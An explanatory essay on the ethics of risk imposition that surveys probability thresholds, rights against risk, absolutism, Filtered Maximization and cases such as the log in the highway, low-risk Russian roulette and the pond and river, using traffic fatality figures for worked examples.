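# Probability thresholds for permissible and wrongful risk imposition

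## What it means to impose a risk, and why no one can avoid it

The ethics of risk imposition concerns acts that might harm other people but are not certain to. Almost everything people do, from cooking to running a chemical plant, is an act of this kind. Some of these acts are plainly permissible and others are plainly wrong, even when no harm follows. Philosophers disagree about what separates them. One proposal is a probability threshold, a chance of harm below which an act is permissible and above which it is wrong.

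A woman drives five miles to a supermarket and five miles home. On the way she passes pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, and a burst tyre or a moment's inattention could make her kill someone, but she gets home without incident. A man enters a stranger's bedroom, loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He leaves, and the stranger never finds out. Neither act hurts anyone, yet the drive is permissible and playing Russian roulette on the stranger is gravely wrong.

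The obvious explanation is the size of the risk. The man took a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Finding the driver's chance takes some calculation.

### The risk in a ten-mile drive

The latest US traffic death rate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026, published that November in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

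That rate covers every road death, including the driver who hits a tree alone at night. Separating out the deaths outside a driver's own car takes a finer breakdown, which exists for 2024. In that year NHTSA counted 17,222 deaths among vehicle occupants, motorcyclists included, in crashes that involved more than one vehicle. Each of these people died in a crash with at least one driver who was in a different vehicle, so they all belong in the sum. The 13,479 occupants who died in single-vehicle crashes do not. A further 8,553 people died who were not in a vehicle at all, most of them pedestrians, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). All road deaths that year came to 39,254. The arithmetic is then:

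- 17,222 + 8,553 = 25,775 deaths outside the vehicle of at least one driver in the crash
- 25,775 ÷ 39,254 = 0.657, their share of all road deaths
- 0.657 × 1.02 = 0.67 such deaths per 100 million miles
- 0.67 × 10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000067 for ten miles, or about 1 in 15 million

This assumes that the 2024 share still held in 2026, but other starting points give similar answers. According to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024. Dividing 25,775 deaths by that distance gives 1 in 13 million for a ten-mile trip. The death rate also tends to be lower in the first half of the year than in the second, but the rate for the whole of 2025 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) is 1.10, which gives 1 in 14 million.

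The result is an average over everyone on the road, and it includes crashes that the surviving driver did nothing to cause. IIHS reports that speeding was a factor in 29 percent of the deaths in 2024. A sober driver who keeps to the limit presumably imposes less risk than 1 in 15 million.

Even on the average figure, the trigger pull was about 2.5 million times as likely to kill as the drive. At two such drives a day, the woman would take more than 3,400 years to make that many. With a gap that wide, a probability threshold seems the natural explanation for why the drive is permissible and the trigger pull is wrong, though the acts also differ in purpose, since the drive is a useful errand and the trigger pull has no point apart from the danger.

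### Whose risk, and how much harm

The 1 in 15 million chance that the driver kills someone is a group risk, the chance that at least one member of a group is harmed. The individual risk, the chance that a given person is harmed, is far smaller. If she passes a thousand people and the danger falls on them evenly, each bears a risk of about 1 in 15 billion. In the bedroom case, the two risks are equal because only one person is in front of the gun.

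An act that puts each person at less risk can still be more likely to harm someone. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith retells a case of David McCarthy's in which a man has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in the river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. Each of them would face a thousandth of the neighbour's risk. But if the million chances are independent, the probability that at least one person is harmed is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Anyone who proposes a limit on risk therefore has to say whether it applies to the risk to each person or to the probability that anyone is harmed.

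A third measure, expected harm, multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. The expected number of people harmed is 0.001 for dumping in the pond and 1 for dumping in the river. Expected harm can also combine injuries of different kinds. Someone who trips over an obstacle in the road might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, and the sum includes all three, each weighted by its probability. But this requires putting bruises and deaths on a common scale.

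All these measures need a probability, and a probability depends on what one takes as given. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work shaped much of this debate, gives an example in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). A man comes home at nine, as always, and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through a series of unpredictable coincidences, closing the circuit releases a small lightning flash in the house next door. The neighbour happens not to be in its path. Thomson argues that if the coincidences were already in place before the man touched the switch, he did impose a high risk on his neighbour. She attributes our reluctance to say that he acted wrongly to a lingering belief that wrongdoing requires fault.

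However, this way of counting has odd results. Once the revolver's cylinder has stopped on an empty chamber, the sleeper has no chance of dying given all the facts, so the man's act would not be risky. A threshold that people can use when deciding what to do has to be based on the chance of harm given what someone in their position could know. The driving figure is such a chance, since it comes from the record of millions of drivers and does not depend on whether a particular pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

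### Risk without harm

The man's act was a pure risk imposition, meaning that he exposed the sleeper to a chance of harm, the harm did not come about, and the sleeper never learned of the risk. Philosophers like such cases because any wrong in them cannot be easily explained by injury or fear.

Thomson rejects an argument that every imposed risk is itself a harm. The argument starts from the fact that people generally prefer a minor harm, such as a bruise, to a small chance of death, so exposing them to that chance puts them at a disadvantage. If putting someone at a disadvantage counts as harming him, then imposing the risk harms him. Thomson replies that people's preference for the bruise does not make the risk a harm, and she can find no harm that Russian roulette did to a victim who never knew about it.

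Other philosophers have tried to find one. Stockholm University's project description, *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, summarises two attempts: Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure to risk lowers a person's welfare, and John Oberdiek holds that it narrows the person's options and so reduces autonomy. Neither proposal removes the question of thresholds. If exposure to risk is a harm, the drive also harmed people, and we still need to explain why it harmed them so much less than the gun harmed the sleeper.

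Even if the sleeper suffered no harm, the man may have infringed one of the sleeper's rights. Smith lists what he takes to be the signs that an act wrongs a particular person, and all of them are present here although the gun never fired. No amount of pleasure for the man could have justified the act. The sleeper or a bystander could have used force, even extreme force, to stop it. And unless the man had a strong reason or excuse, the state could punish him severely.

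An act infringes a right if it goes against that right, and violates the right if it is also unjustified. Smith illustrates the difference with another of McCarthy's cases. You own a large stock of a drug, and I suddenly fall ill and will die without some of it. There is no time to ask you or to get the drug elsewhere, so I take a dose. I have infringed your property right but not violated it, because saving my life justified taking the drug. For someone who believes that rights are absolute, every infringement is a violation.

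### The log in the highway

The simplest explanation of what was wrong with the roulette is the Risk Thesis, according to which we have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, however small. Thomson, who uses "claims" where others use "rights", tests the thesis on a more ordinary act.

D is clearing land beside a highway and throws a log into the road, not caring where it lands. C, who walks that way to work every morning, sees the log in time and does not trip. D seems to have acted wrongly, even though he caused no harm. If the Risk Thesis is true, he acted wrongly because he imposed a risk on C without justification, and C had a right that he not do so. Thomson says that being able to explain such cases this way would be a boon to moral theory.

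Thomson then considers people who were less likely to trip over the log. E and F sometimes walk along the highway in the morning, but not every day, and she asks whether D infringed their rights too. She asks the same about G, who was in Hong Kong that day. G was most unlikely to trip, but he might have changed his plans, flown in, walked down the highway and fallen. If any risk at all is enough, D infringed a right of G's and of every other person in the universe who could have got to that road. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights that does not commit her to this.

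Her own explanation of why it was wrong to throw the log doesn't rely on a right against risk. Throwing logs into a public highway is illegal, partly because the danger to everyone would rise steeply if people were generally free to dump debris there. If the town had set aside a little-used stretch of road for dumping, D would have done nothing wrong by throwing his log there, even with C walking past each day. She explains the roulette case differently. The man imposed a high risk of death, and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. In her view, that is enough to make the act wrong, whether or not the victim had a right against it.

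Thomson's explanation may not fully explain the roulette case. It accounts for why the act was wrong, but not for how the man wronged the sleeper in particular, as the signs on Smith's list suggest he did. Her treatment of the log case is more convincing, because it is hard to say who would be wronged there.

### The paralysis problem

G is a problem for the Risk Thesis. A worse problem is that, if rights are absolute, the thesis forbids nearly everything people do. A person who puts bread in a toaster creates some risk, which Smith puts in the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. On the Risk Thesis, that infringes the neighbour's right. If rights are absolute, no infringement is ever permissible, so no one may make toast. The same reasoning forbids lighting a stove or driving. Americans drove the equivalent of some 329 billion ten-mile trips in 2024, and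 each would have violated somebody's rights.

Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. The libertarian Robert Nozick was the first to discuss the place of risk in theories of moral rights, according to Stockholm University. He saw that acts which merely risk crossing another person's boundary "pose serious problems" for a view like his. Two of his beliefs made the difficulty acute. He held rights to be very nearly absolute. Smith reports that he thought it wrong to infringe a right even to reduce the total number of infringements, and left room for an exception only to avert a moral catastrophe. He also took a right against a risk to be as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together, these beliefs imply that imposing a one-in-15-million chance of death on a pedestrian is as strictly forbidden as killing one.

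Nozick considered two remedies, and neither was entirely satisfactory. One was to ban all risky acts, which would again leave people unable to act. The other was to allow risky acts and require compensation when they cause harm, but a victim who dies cannot be compensated.

Shelly Kagan pictures someone who tries to live by such a prohibition as huddled in a corner. Even that person may still impose risks. Thomson holds that people can cause harm, and so infringe rights, by failing to act as well as by acting. On this view, someone who stays in the corner while a pan burns on the stove is imposing a risk on the people upstairs. If that is right, nobody could fully respect an absolute right against every risk.

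Making toast is plainly permissible, so some part of the reasoning must be wrong. One can hold that rights are absolute but protect only against high risks. One can hold, as McCarthy does, that people have a right against every risk but that good enough reasons can override it. Or one can deny that a chance of one in billions belongs in moral reasoning at all.

### Three jobs for a threshold

Both the first and the last of these replies draw a line somewhere on the scale of probability, but the lines do different work.

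A probability threshold can determine which risks a person may ignore. Under the de minimis principle, a person may leave a possibility out of a decision if its probability is below a set value. If that value is one in a hundred million, someone making toast does not have to consider the chance that this will kill a neighbour, provided the chance is lower than that.

A threshold can also mark where a right begins. A risk below it still counts against the act, and imposing that risk for no reason may still be wrong, as D's log was on Thomson's account. But no one has a right that the agent refrain. This matters because, as Stockholm University notes, a person's permission to fight back and claim to compensation both depend on having had that right.

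A threshold can also be a ceiling, a level of risk above which an act is forbidden whatever good would come of it. The level at which a right against risk begins need not be a ceiling, unless rights are absolute. Thomson allows that there may be good reason to impose even a high risk of harm on someone.

One person could accept all three thresholds and set them at very different probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that we may ignore a chance of death below one in a hundred million, that people have a right not to be exposed to a chance of one in a hundred thousand or more, and that nothing justifies exposing an unwilling stranger to a chance above one in ten. A one-in-a-million risk would then deserve some weight but infringe no right. A one-in-a-thousand risk would infringe a right, though an ambulance driver with a dying patient on board might be justified in imposing it.

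Philosophers who appear to disagree about whether there is a threshold, or where it lies, are often talking about different thresholds, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. For example, the 25,775 deaths in 2024 are a good reason not to ignore the risk in a ten-mile drive, but they do not settle whether any pedestrian along the route had a right that the driver stay at home.

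## A right against high risks only

The High-Risk Thesis is the claim that we have a right only against risks of harm above some threshold. In Smith's more exact version, each of us has a right that others not act in ways that give us more than a fixed chance, t, of coming to harm as a result. The thesis concerns individual risk, and "harm" covers only physical injury and death.

### What a fixed line achieves

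A threshold anywhere between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 6 gives the right verdict on both the drive and the roulette, so a defender of the thesis can be sure of these cases without knowing exactly where the threshold falls.

The High-Risk Thesis also leaves people free to live ordinary lives without making rights trivial. Anyone who accepts a right against every risk, and also thinks it permissible to make toast, has to say that a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right. Smith finds this jarring, and philosophers call it the "cheapening of rights" problem. The objection does not depend on absolutism about rights, since one can agree that saving a life justifies taking someone else's medicine and still deny that a small pleasure could ever justify infringing a right. The High-Risk Thesis avoids the problem because it gives the neighbour no right against the small risk that making toast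 imposes.

The thesis also fits what we think about self-defence. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, observes that people may use force to stop some risky acts, but not to stop a neighbour from turning on a gas stove. If people may use force only to protect a right, and the right covers only risks of t or higher, this rules out force in the stove case but not in the revolver case. McCarthy rejects the High-Risk Thesis and explains the difference differently, but the threshold explanation is simpler.

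Other rights have no such minimum. Thomson holds that a judge who pinches a lawyer's nose infringes one of the lawyer's claims, however little it hurts. A defender of the thesis therefore has to explain why a tiny trespass infringes a right and a tiny risk does not. The best answer is probably that people can easily avoid tiny trespasses but can't get through the day without imposing some risk on others.

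### Thomson's doubts

Thomson formulated the High-Risk Thesis as a possible replacement for the Risk Thesis, then asked "how high is high?" In the log case, she asks whether we should suppose that D imposed a high risk on C, who walked that way every morning, but not on E, F and G. The thesis cannot settle this without a numerical threshold. McCarthy warns against giving this problem too much weight, since his own theory also leaves a good deal to intuition, including how much good it takes to justify infringing a right.

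Thomson also doubts that the risk has a size at all. A one-in-ten chance of a bruise is much less serious than a one-in-ten chance of death, so the size of a risk must depend on the gravity of the harm as well as its probability. In Russian roulette with n bullets in m chambers, the victim has an n in m chance of one particular harm, death. But C might have tripped over the log and got a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. Thomson concludes that there is no such thing as *the* harm that D risked, and therefore no such thing as the size of the risk he imposed on C, which would leave nothing to compare with a threshold.

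Thomson's doubt goes too far. Smith's version of the thesis avoids the difficulty by considering only the chance of any injury at all, but it then treats a likely bruise as seriously as a likely death. McCarthy measures the size of a risk by its expected harm. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken arm as 100 and death as 100,000, and that, according to the log, C has a 1 in 100 chance of a bruise, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken arm and a 1 in a million chance of death. The expected harm is 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21 units, which can serve as the size of the risk. The harm values are open to dispute, and a limit on expected harm is no longer a plain limit on probability. Thomson's doubt does show that a plain probability limit makes sense only for one kind of harm at a time.

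In her own view, the man acted wrongly simply because he imposed a high risk without good reason. This view does not depend on a right, so it avoids both doubts. She argues that an act can sometimes be permissible because it will probably benefit someone, even if no benefit follows, and that an act can likewise be impermissible because it will probably harm someone, even if no harm follows.

McCarthy's discussion of self-defence suggests a gap in Thomson's account of why the act was wrong. People often ought not to be rude, but nobody may use force to stop them. So an act's wrongness does not explain why the sleeper may fight back. A right against the risk would explain this, which is a reason to add the High-Risk Thesis, or some other right against risk, to Thomson's account.

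### Song's three principles

The philosopher Fei Song develops the thesis in more detail in *High Risks, Rights and Permissibility* (2017), which defends a prima facie right against high risks, meaning one that strong enough considerations can override. In *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019), Song calls the view the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis. It holds that imposing a risk infringes a right only when the risk is high, and that even then the act is permissible if it satisfies any one of three principles.

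- **Consent:** the person who bears the risk agrees to it, as a patient agrees to a dangerous operation.
- **Disaster prevention:** the agent can expect the act to prevent a disaster. An engineer might open a floodgate, endangering a farmhouse, to keep a dam from bursting above a city.
- **Reciprocity:** the people at risk are allowed to impose the same risk on the agent. If all the farmers in a valley may clear tree stumps with explosives, each may expose the others to that danger.

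For Song, the threshold marks where a right begins and is not a ceiling. Song defends this right on rule-utilitarian grounds, judging a rule by how much good comes of having it. Song argues that a right against high risks produces more utility overall because it shapes what people expect of one another and gives them incentives. This suggests, in answer to Thomson's question about how high is high, that the threshold belongs wherever a society that observed it would be best off, though finding that point would take a lot of evidence.

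Reciprocity is the weakest of the three principles. As Song worded it in 2017, it seems to allow people to play Russian roulette on their sleeping neighbours in a town where everyone may do the same to everyone else. In reply to Nozick, Smith considers a similar society, where a practice like low-risk roulette is an entrenched custom, as in Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery". He doubts that the custom would make much moral difference. The farmers' case is more convincing because each farmer gains from the arrangement, so the principle probably needs to require such a benefit.

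### Why absolutists need a line

Song's right has exceptions. Absolutists, who believe that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do, need a threshold for a different reason. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives three examples of such views: Kant held that one must always keep a promise, Elizabeth Anscombe that one must never knowingly punish the innocent, and Nozick, apparently, that one must never violate a person's rights against coercion. These prohibitions are clear when the facts are certain. Huemer asks what they imply about an act that has only some probability, p, of being of the forbidden kind, and finds three options worth considering.

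An absolutist could hold that the act is wrong whenever p is above zero. Under Kant's rule, this would make every act wrong, because anything someone does today has some chance of breaking a promise they made and have forgotten. The paralysis problem therefore arises for promises as well as for physical danger.

An absolutist could instead tolerate any risk short of certainty. The prohibition then applies only when p equals 1, and in all other cases enough good can justify the act. But almost nothing is certain, since even a man who fires a fully loaded revolver at someone's head might have a faulty cartridge. An absolute ban on killing would therefore hardly ever apply, and Huemer thinks it would have little point.

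The remaining option is to set a risk threshold between 0 and 1. Good consequences can justify an act whose risk is below the threshold, but nothing can justify one whose risk is above it. Song's view has no such ceiling. Huemer objects to this option too, because a person can perform two acts whose risks are each below the threshold but together exceed it.

Huemer uses criminal trials to show how hard it is to choose a threshold. If courts had to be absolutely certain of guilt, they could never punish anyone, but if they accept anything less, they are virtually certain to punish some innocent people over many trials. An absolutist who wants to have courts must say how much doubt is acceptable.

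Absolutists would still need a probability threshold if they forbade only intentional harm to the innocent. Some might hope otherwise, because a pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but presumably knows whether he is trying to kill them. He could then obey a zero-tolerance rule without being paralysed. Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, so even this knowledge is not certain. Limiting the rule to conscious intentions might fix that, but a more serious problem remains. An agent may clearly intend to harm a particular person, because doing so would do a great deal of good, yet be unsure whether that person is innocent. Absolutists would still have to say how likely innocence must be before the harm is forbidden.

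Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, turns part of this argument into a proof. The proof covers any theory that absolutely prohibits some acts because of their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, without comparing the acts to their alternatives. Such a theory must contain a fixed threshold if it always gives a verdict, permits some risky acts, and absolutely forbids others that are not certain to break a rule. The threshold could be on the probability of wrongdoing, on an average such as expected harm, or on how widely the possible outcomes vary. Lee-Stronach also shows that absolutists can do without a fixed threshold if they let an act's permissibility depend on the alternatives.

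### Filter first, then choose the best

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, builds a decision procedure called Filtered Maximization around a threshold of this kind. The agent first discards every act that carries too much risk of breaching a duty, however much good the act might do. The agent then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value, counting all possible good and bad results.

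To apply the filter, the agent gives each possible outcome a "duty value", which measures how well or badly the outcome respects the agent's duties. Barrington supposes that killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and breaking a promise has a value of −10,000. An act's expected duty value is calculated like expected harm, but with duty values in place of harms. If the filter removes acts whose expected duty value is below −1,000, the greatest permissible chance of killing one person is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. For killing two people it is 1 in 20,000, and for breaking a promise it is 1 in 10.

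In Barrington's example, Gary wants to drive to work and has several cars in his garage. One runs on a battery that also powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so a crash would kill 8 billion people.

| Gary's option | Chance of a fatal outcome | Deaths if it happens | Expected duty value | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | about 0 | – | about 0 | Yes |
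| Unsafe car | more than 1 in 10,000 | 1 | below −1,000 | No |
| Safe car | 1 in 1 million | 1 | −10 | Yes |
| Self-driving car | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | −0.001 | Yes |
| Nuclear car | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | −80 billion | No |

If the only options that pass are staying at home and taking the safe car, Gary should drive as long as getting to work is worth more than 10 units. If the self-driving car is also available and costs no more, he should take that, because it gets him to work with less risk.

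Simpler models of absolutism do not get all these cases right. If killing has infinite disvalue, any chance of killing makes an act infinitely bad, so Gary can never drive. If Gary instead ignores small chances, he can drive the safe car but has no reason to prefer the self-driving one. Filtered Maximization forbids large risks absolutely but still counts small ones. It can also handle Thomson's log, since bruises, broken arms and deaths can all have duty values.

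What the procedure permits is less clear. Barrington describes any act that survives the filter as permissible, and choosing the best survivor as going beyond what duty requires. Taken literally, that allows someone to expose a stranger to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death for no reason, because the expected duty value is only −500. Requiring the agent to choose the best survivor would rule this out. Another problem arises when every option fails the filter. A driver whose brakes have failed, with pedestrians on both sides, may have no option with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and the procedure as stated would then permit none of the driver's options.

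### One bullet in 100,000 revolvers

The best-known objection to a fixed threshold is low-risk Russian roulette, a case that goes back to Nozick and Thomson. Suppose, as Smith does, that the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man puts a single bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The revolvers have 600,000 chambers in total, so the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. This is below the threshold, so on the High-Risk Thesis the man has infringed no right. Yet he seems to have wronged the sleeper just as he did with one revolver. His enjoyment could not justify the act, and a bystander could permissibly stop him.

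Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. With N revolvers the chance of death is 1 in 6N, so enough revolvers will bring the risk below any threshold above zero. With 2.5 million revolvers, the risk is 1 in 15 million, the same as the driver's chance of killing anyone on her shopping trip, so a threshold low enough to prohibit the gunman's act would also prohibit her trip.

In McCarthy's version, a man goes for a drive in the country every Sunday, purely for pleasure, and exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million chance of death. One Sunday he could instead get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The victim, the probability, the harm and the benefit are all the same. If only the roulette is wrong, no threshold on probability or expected harm can explain why. McCarthy looks for the explanation in what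 the man intends, and Smith looks for it in how normal the harm would be.

Filtered Maximization has the same problem. In Smith's case the expected duty value is −10,000,000 ÷ 600,000, or about −17, so the act easily passes the filter. If the player's enjoyment is worth more than 17 units and he has no better option, Filtered Maximization implies that he should pull the trigger.

A defender of the threshold could question our reaction to the case. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, points to psychological evidence that people's intuitions about risk are often naive or inconsistent and that people overweight small probabilities. Perhaps we picture a gun at someone's head and overlook the other 99,999 revolvers. This reply is partly persuasive. Smith is inclined to think that a bystander could still use extreme force, but it is hard to see how killing the player could be a proportionate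 way to prevent a 1 in 600,000 chance of death. However, the objection to the threshold does not depend on extreme force. A bystander could surely grab the player's wrist, but nobody may grab the steering wheel of a careful driver who poses the same risk.

Nozick suggests that Russian roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster. McCarthy's example of a Sunday driver, who drives only for his own pleasure, also counts against the appeal to social value.

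The most promising reply is that, besides a right against high risks, people might have a second right that nobody gamble with their lives by aiming a weapon at them, whatever the odds. This would have to be a separate right. According to McCarthy, the bad outcomes that are especially hard to justify when someone intends them are plausibly those that people have a right against. If Jones has no right against a one-in-a-million risk, that rule about intentions doesn't apply to it.

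The second right gives the correct verdict on low-risk roulette, but because it rules out such gambles at any odds, it also covers the original case with one revolver and six chambers. The threshold is then no longer needed to explain why the original game was wrong, although explaining this was one of its main attractions. It would still be needed in other cases, such as distinguishing careful from reckless driving, where nobody is aiming at anyone.

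### The pond and the river

The other main objection concerns risks to many people, rather than to a single victim as in Russian roulette. It comes from McCarthy's case of the man with a toxic chemical, which McCarthy based on an example of Dennis McKerlie's. In McCarthy's version, the man also has a perfectly safe but expensive way to get rid of the chemical. The neighbour at the pond would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each of the million people downstream would face a 1 in a million chance. McCarthy assumes, for the sake of argument, that 1 in 100,000 is a high risk and 1 in a million is not.

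| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Individual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that someone dies | 0.001% | about 63%, if the risks are independent |
| Expected deaths | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Rights infringed on the High-Risk Thesis | 1 | 0 |

Using the river is about 63,000 times as likely to kill someone, yet on the High-Risk Thesis only using the pond infringes a right, so the river is the better choice, other things being equal. McCarthy's intuition is the opposite. If saving the cost of safe disposal does not justify using the pond, it cannot justify using the river either. The natural explanation is that the rights of the million people somehow add up, but on the High-Risk Thesis none of them has a right against so small a risk. McCarthy admits that philosophers understand very little about how rights combine, and does not regard the case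 as decisive.

Again, lowering the threshold only changes the numbers. For any threshold t, a polluter can expose 2/t people to a risk of t/2 each. Each person's risk is below the threshold, but one death is expected, and the chance that someone dies is still about 63 percent.

A defender of the thesis can point out that pouring the chemical into the river may be wrong even if it infringes no one's rights. Thomson's account of the roulette case could be extended to this one, since the man creates a high risk that someone will die, and saving money is a poor reason to do that. This has the same problem as her original account. The people downstream could surely use some force to stop him, and it is unclear what entitles them to do so if they have no right against his act.

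Another repair is to give the group a right of its own, though the million people downstream may have nothing in common except the river. According to Stockholm University's project description, McKerlie thought that only group rights could stop a theory of rights from recommending that people spread risks thinly. He also thought that group rights conflict with the individualism of such theories, which are about what each person can claim.

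A limit on group risk could be a separate rule against acts that are too likely to kill anyone at all, rather than a right. Filtered Maximization already includes a similar rule, because it adds up the duty value of every possible death, whoever the victim is. The river has an expected duty value of −10 million and fails the filter by a wide margin, while the pond scores −100 and passes. With these numbers, the procedure ranks the two options correctly, although it allows the pond if safe disposal costs enough.

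A flat limit on group risk would forbid too much, however. Consider a delivery firm with 10,000 vans that each cover 15,000 miles a year. Drivers are involved in an average of 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, counting only victims who were outside at least one driver's vehicle in the crash. At that rate, the fleet's 150 million miles will lead to about one such death a year. The expected toll is the same as in the river case, and the chance that someone dies is also about 63 percent. Any limit on total danger that rules out the river case also rules out running the fleet for a year, if that counts as a single act. The fleet seems permissible because it does a lot of good and the firm has no perfectly safe way to deliver parcels. A group limit that takes account of this has to weigh the good against the danger, so it cannot be fixed.

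The group limit also needs a specified measure of risk. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the chemical reacts with something in the river and poisons everyone downstream, so that the million risks are no longer independent. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before. But the chance that anyone dies falls from 63 percent to one in a million, because either everyone dies or no one does. A limit on the probability that someone is killed would forbid the first version of the river case and allow the second, in which a million people could die at once.

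## Weighing every risk, with no threshold

If the delivery fleet is permissible because of the good it does, perhaps we should drop the threshold and weigh good against danger in every case, as McCarthy proposes. He accepts the Risk Thesis, so in his view both the driver and the man with the revolver infringed someone's right, but only the driver had a good enough reason to do so.

### How the weighing works

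McCarthy's argument starts from a case in which a sick man may take a dose of someone else's drug to save his own life, which suggests that rights are not absolute. An absolutist could reply that the owner has only a right that nobody take the drug impermissibly. But then the right explains nothing, because we have to know whether the act is permissible before we know whether it infringes the right. The absolutist could instead say that the right has a built-in exception for people who would die without the drug. McCarthy answers, following Thomson, that the sick man owes the owner compensation afterwards, and would not owe it if the owner had no right to the drug.

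It would be wrong for the man to take the drug for a pleasure comparable to drinking a glass of wine, or to save his life if the owner also needed it to survive. Whether infringing a right is permissible therefore depends on both the good that results and the burden on the right-holder. McCarthy's Trade-off Idea, which he takes from Thomson, is that an infringement is permissible if the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. He does not say how much is sufficient, but the good must be greater than the burden, probably much greater, and perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. That last condition would prevent many people's small pleasures from together justifying a serious burden on one person.

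When the infringement is the imposition of a risk, the burden is the expected harm, as in the log case. A 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm, a 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm, and a certain 1-unit harm are equal burdens.

The same approach explains, without a threshold, when people may use force. McCarthy holds that people may use force only against impermissible infringements, and only in proportion to the danger. Turning on a gas stove infringes the neighbour's right, but permissibly, so the neighbour may not use force to stop it.

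### Driving, speeding and radiation

McCarthy applies the idea to three kinds of act but gives no numbers for the last two. The table below uses the scale from the log case, on which a bruise counts as 1 unit and death as 100,000, and an illustrative requirement that the good be at least ten times the burden. The probabilities for speeding and radiation are invented.

| Act | Chance of killing a given person | Burden in units | Good needed in units |
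|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday drive past Jones's house | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Speeding past a pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Exposing someone to high levels of radiation | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The Sunday drive's risk to Jones counts as a tenth of a bruise, which a morning's pleasure can easily outweigh. Speeding is justified only if it does at least as much good as sparing someone a broken arm. Getting a critically injured passenger to hospital does that much good, but arriving five minutes early does not. McCarthy reaches the same verdicts. Since so little good is enough to justify a small risk, he sees no need for a threshold between high and low risks.

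The weighing still produces limits. If the drive is worth 5 units to the driver, the burden on Jones may be at most 0.5 units, so the chance of killing him may be at most 1 in 200,000. A more valuable trip would raise that limit. In effect this is a sliding threshold, but nobody has to choose it separately.

McCarthy says that in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent. But on the table's values, enough good would justify it, because saving one life is worth 100,000 units. The general difficulty, as Barrington describes it, is that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should be able to outweigh a larger risk. To keep his verdict, McCarthy would have to say that no amount of good can justify a burden above some level, and his theory would then contain a threshold. He would probably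 do better to give up the verdict, since it seems permissible to expose one person to a one-in-ten chance of death if that is the only way to save a city.

### Are these rights too cheap?

On McCarthy's view, a woman who drives past a thousand people on her way to buy groceries infringes a thousand rights, but is justified in doing so because she is getting groceries. Smith calls this problem the "cheapening of rights" and illustrates it with the example of making toast. Many philosophers think of rights as trumps, meaning that some reasons for acting, such as wanting a small pleasure, can never override them. Thomson resists the metaphor but suggests that rights might still be "high cards", and a right that can be overridden for a slice of toast is hardly even a high card.

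McCarthy replies that people probably don't take risks seriously enough, especially tiny risks to very large numbers of people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. He suspects that the habit of claiming more and more rights, and treating them all as absolute, is what devalues them in public debate. He adds that philosophers may need a right against every risk to explain which acts are permissible, even if nobody should invoke that right in everyday arguments.

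This reply addresses the worry that people will lose respect for rights. But Smith's objection is about what a right is, so it would stand even if nobody outside philosophy heard of the Risk Thesis. A comparison with theft illustrates the objection. Suppose a death counts as a harm of $10 million, so that a one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as a burden of one cent. If a wish for toast justifies imposing that risk on a neighbour, it should also justify taking a cent from the neighbour's purse to buy the bread. Yet most people would call the theft wrong, though trivial.

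McCarthy's account of consent partly answers this objection. On this account, someone about to infringe a right should ask first, even when the good outweighs the burden, unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking a neighbour for a cent is easy, whereas a driver cannot ask everyone along her route. The answer is only partial because a man with a single neighbour could easily ask permission to make toast every morning, and nobody thinks he should.

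### Roulette for a slice of toast

Low-risk roulette is a harder case because simple weighing leads to the same conclusion about it as about the Sunday drive. McCarthy therefore also considers the agent's intentions. On a familiar account, a bad outcome is harder to justify when it is part of the agent's reason for acting, as the risk to Jones is for the roulette player, than when the agent merely foresees it, as the driver does.

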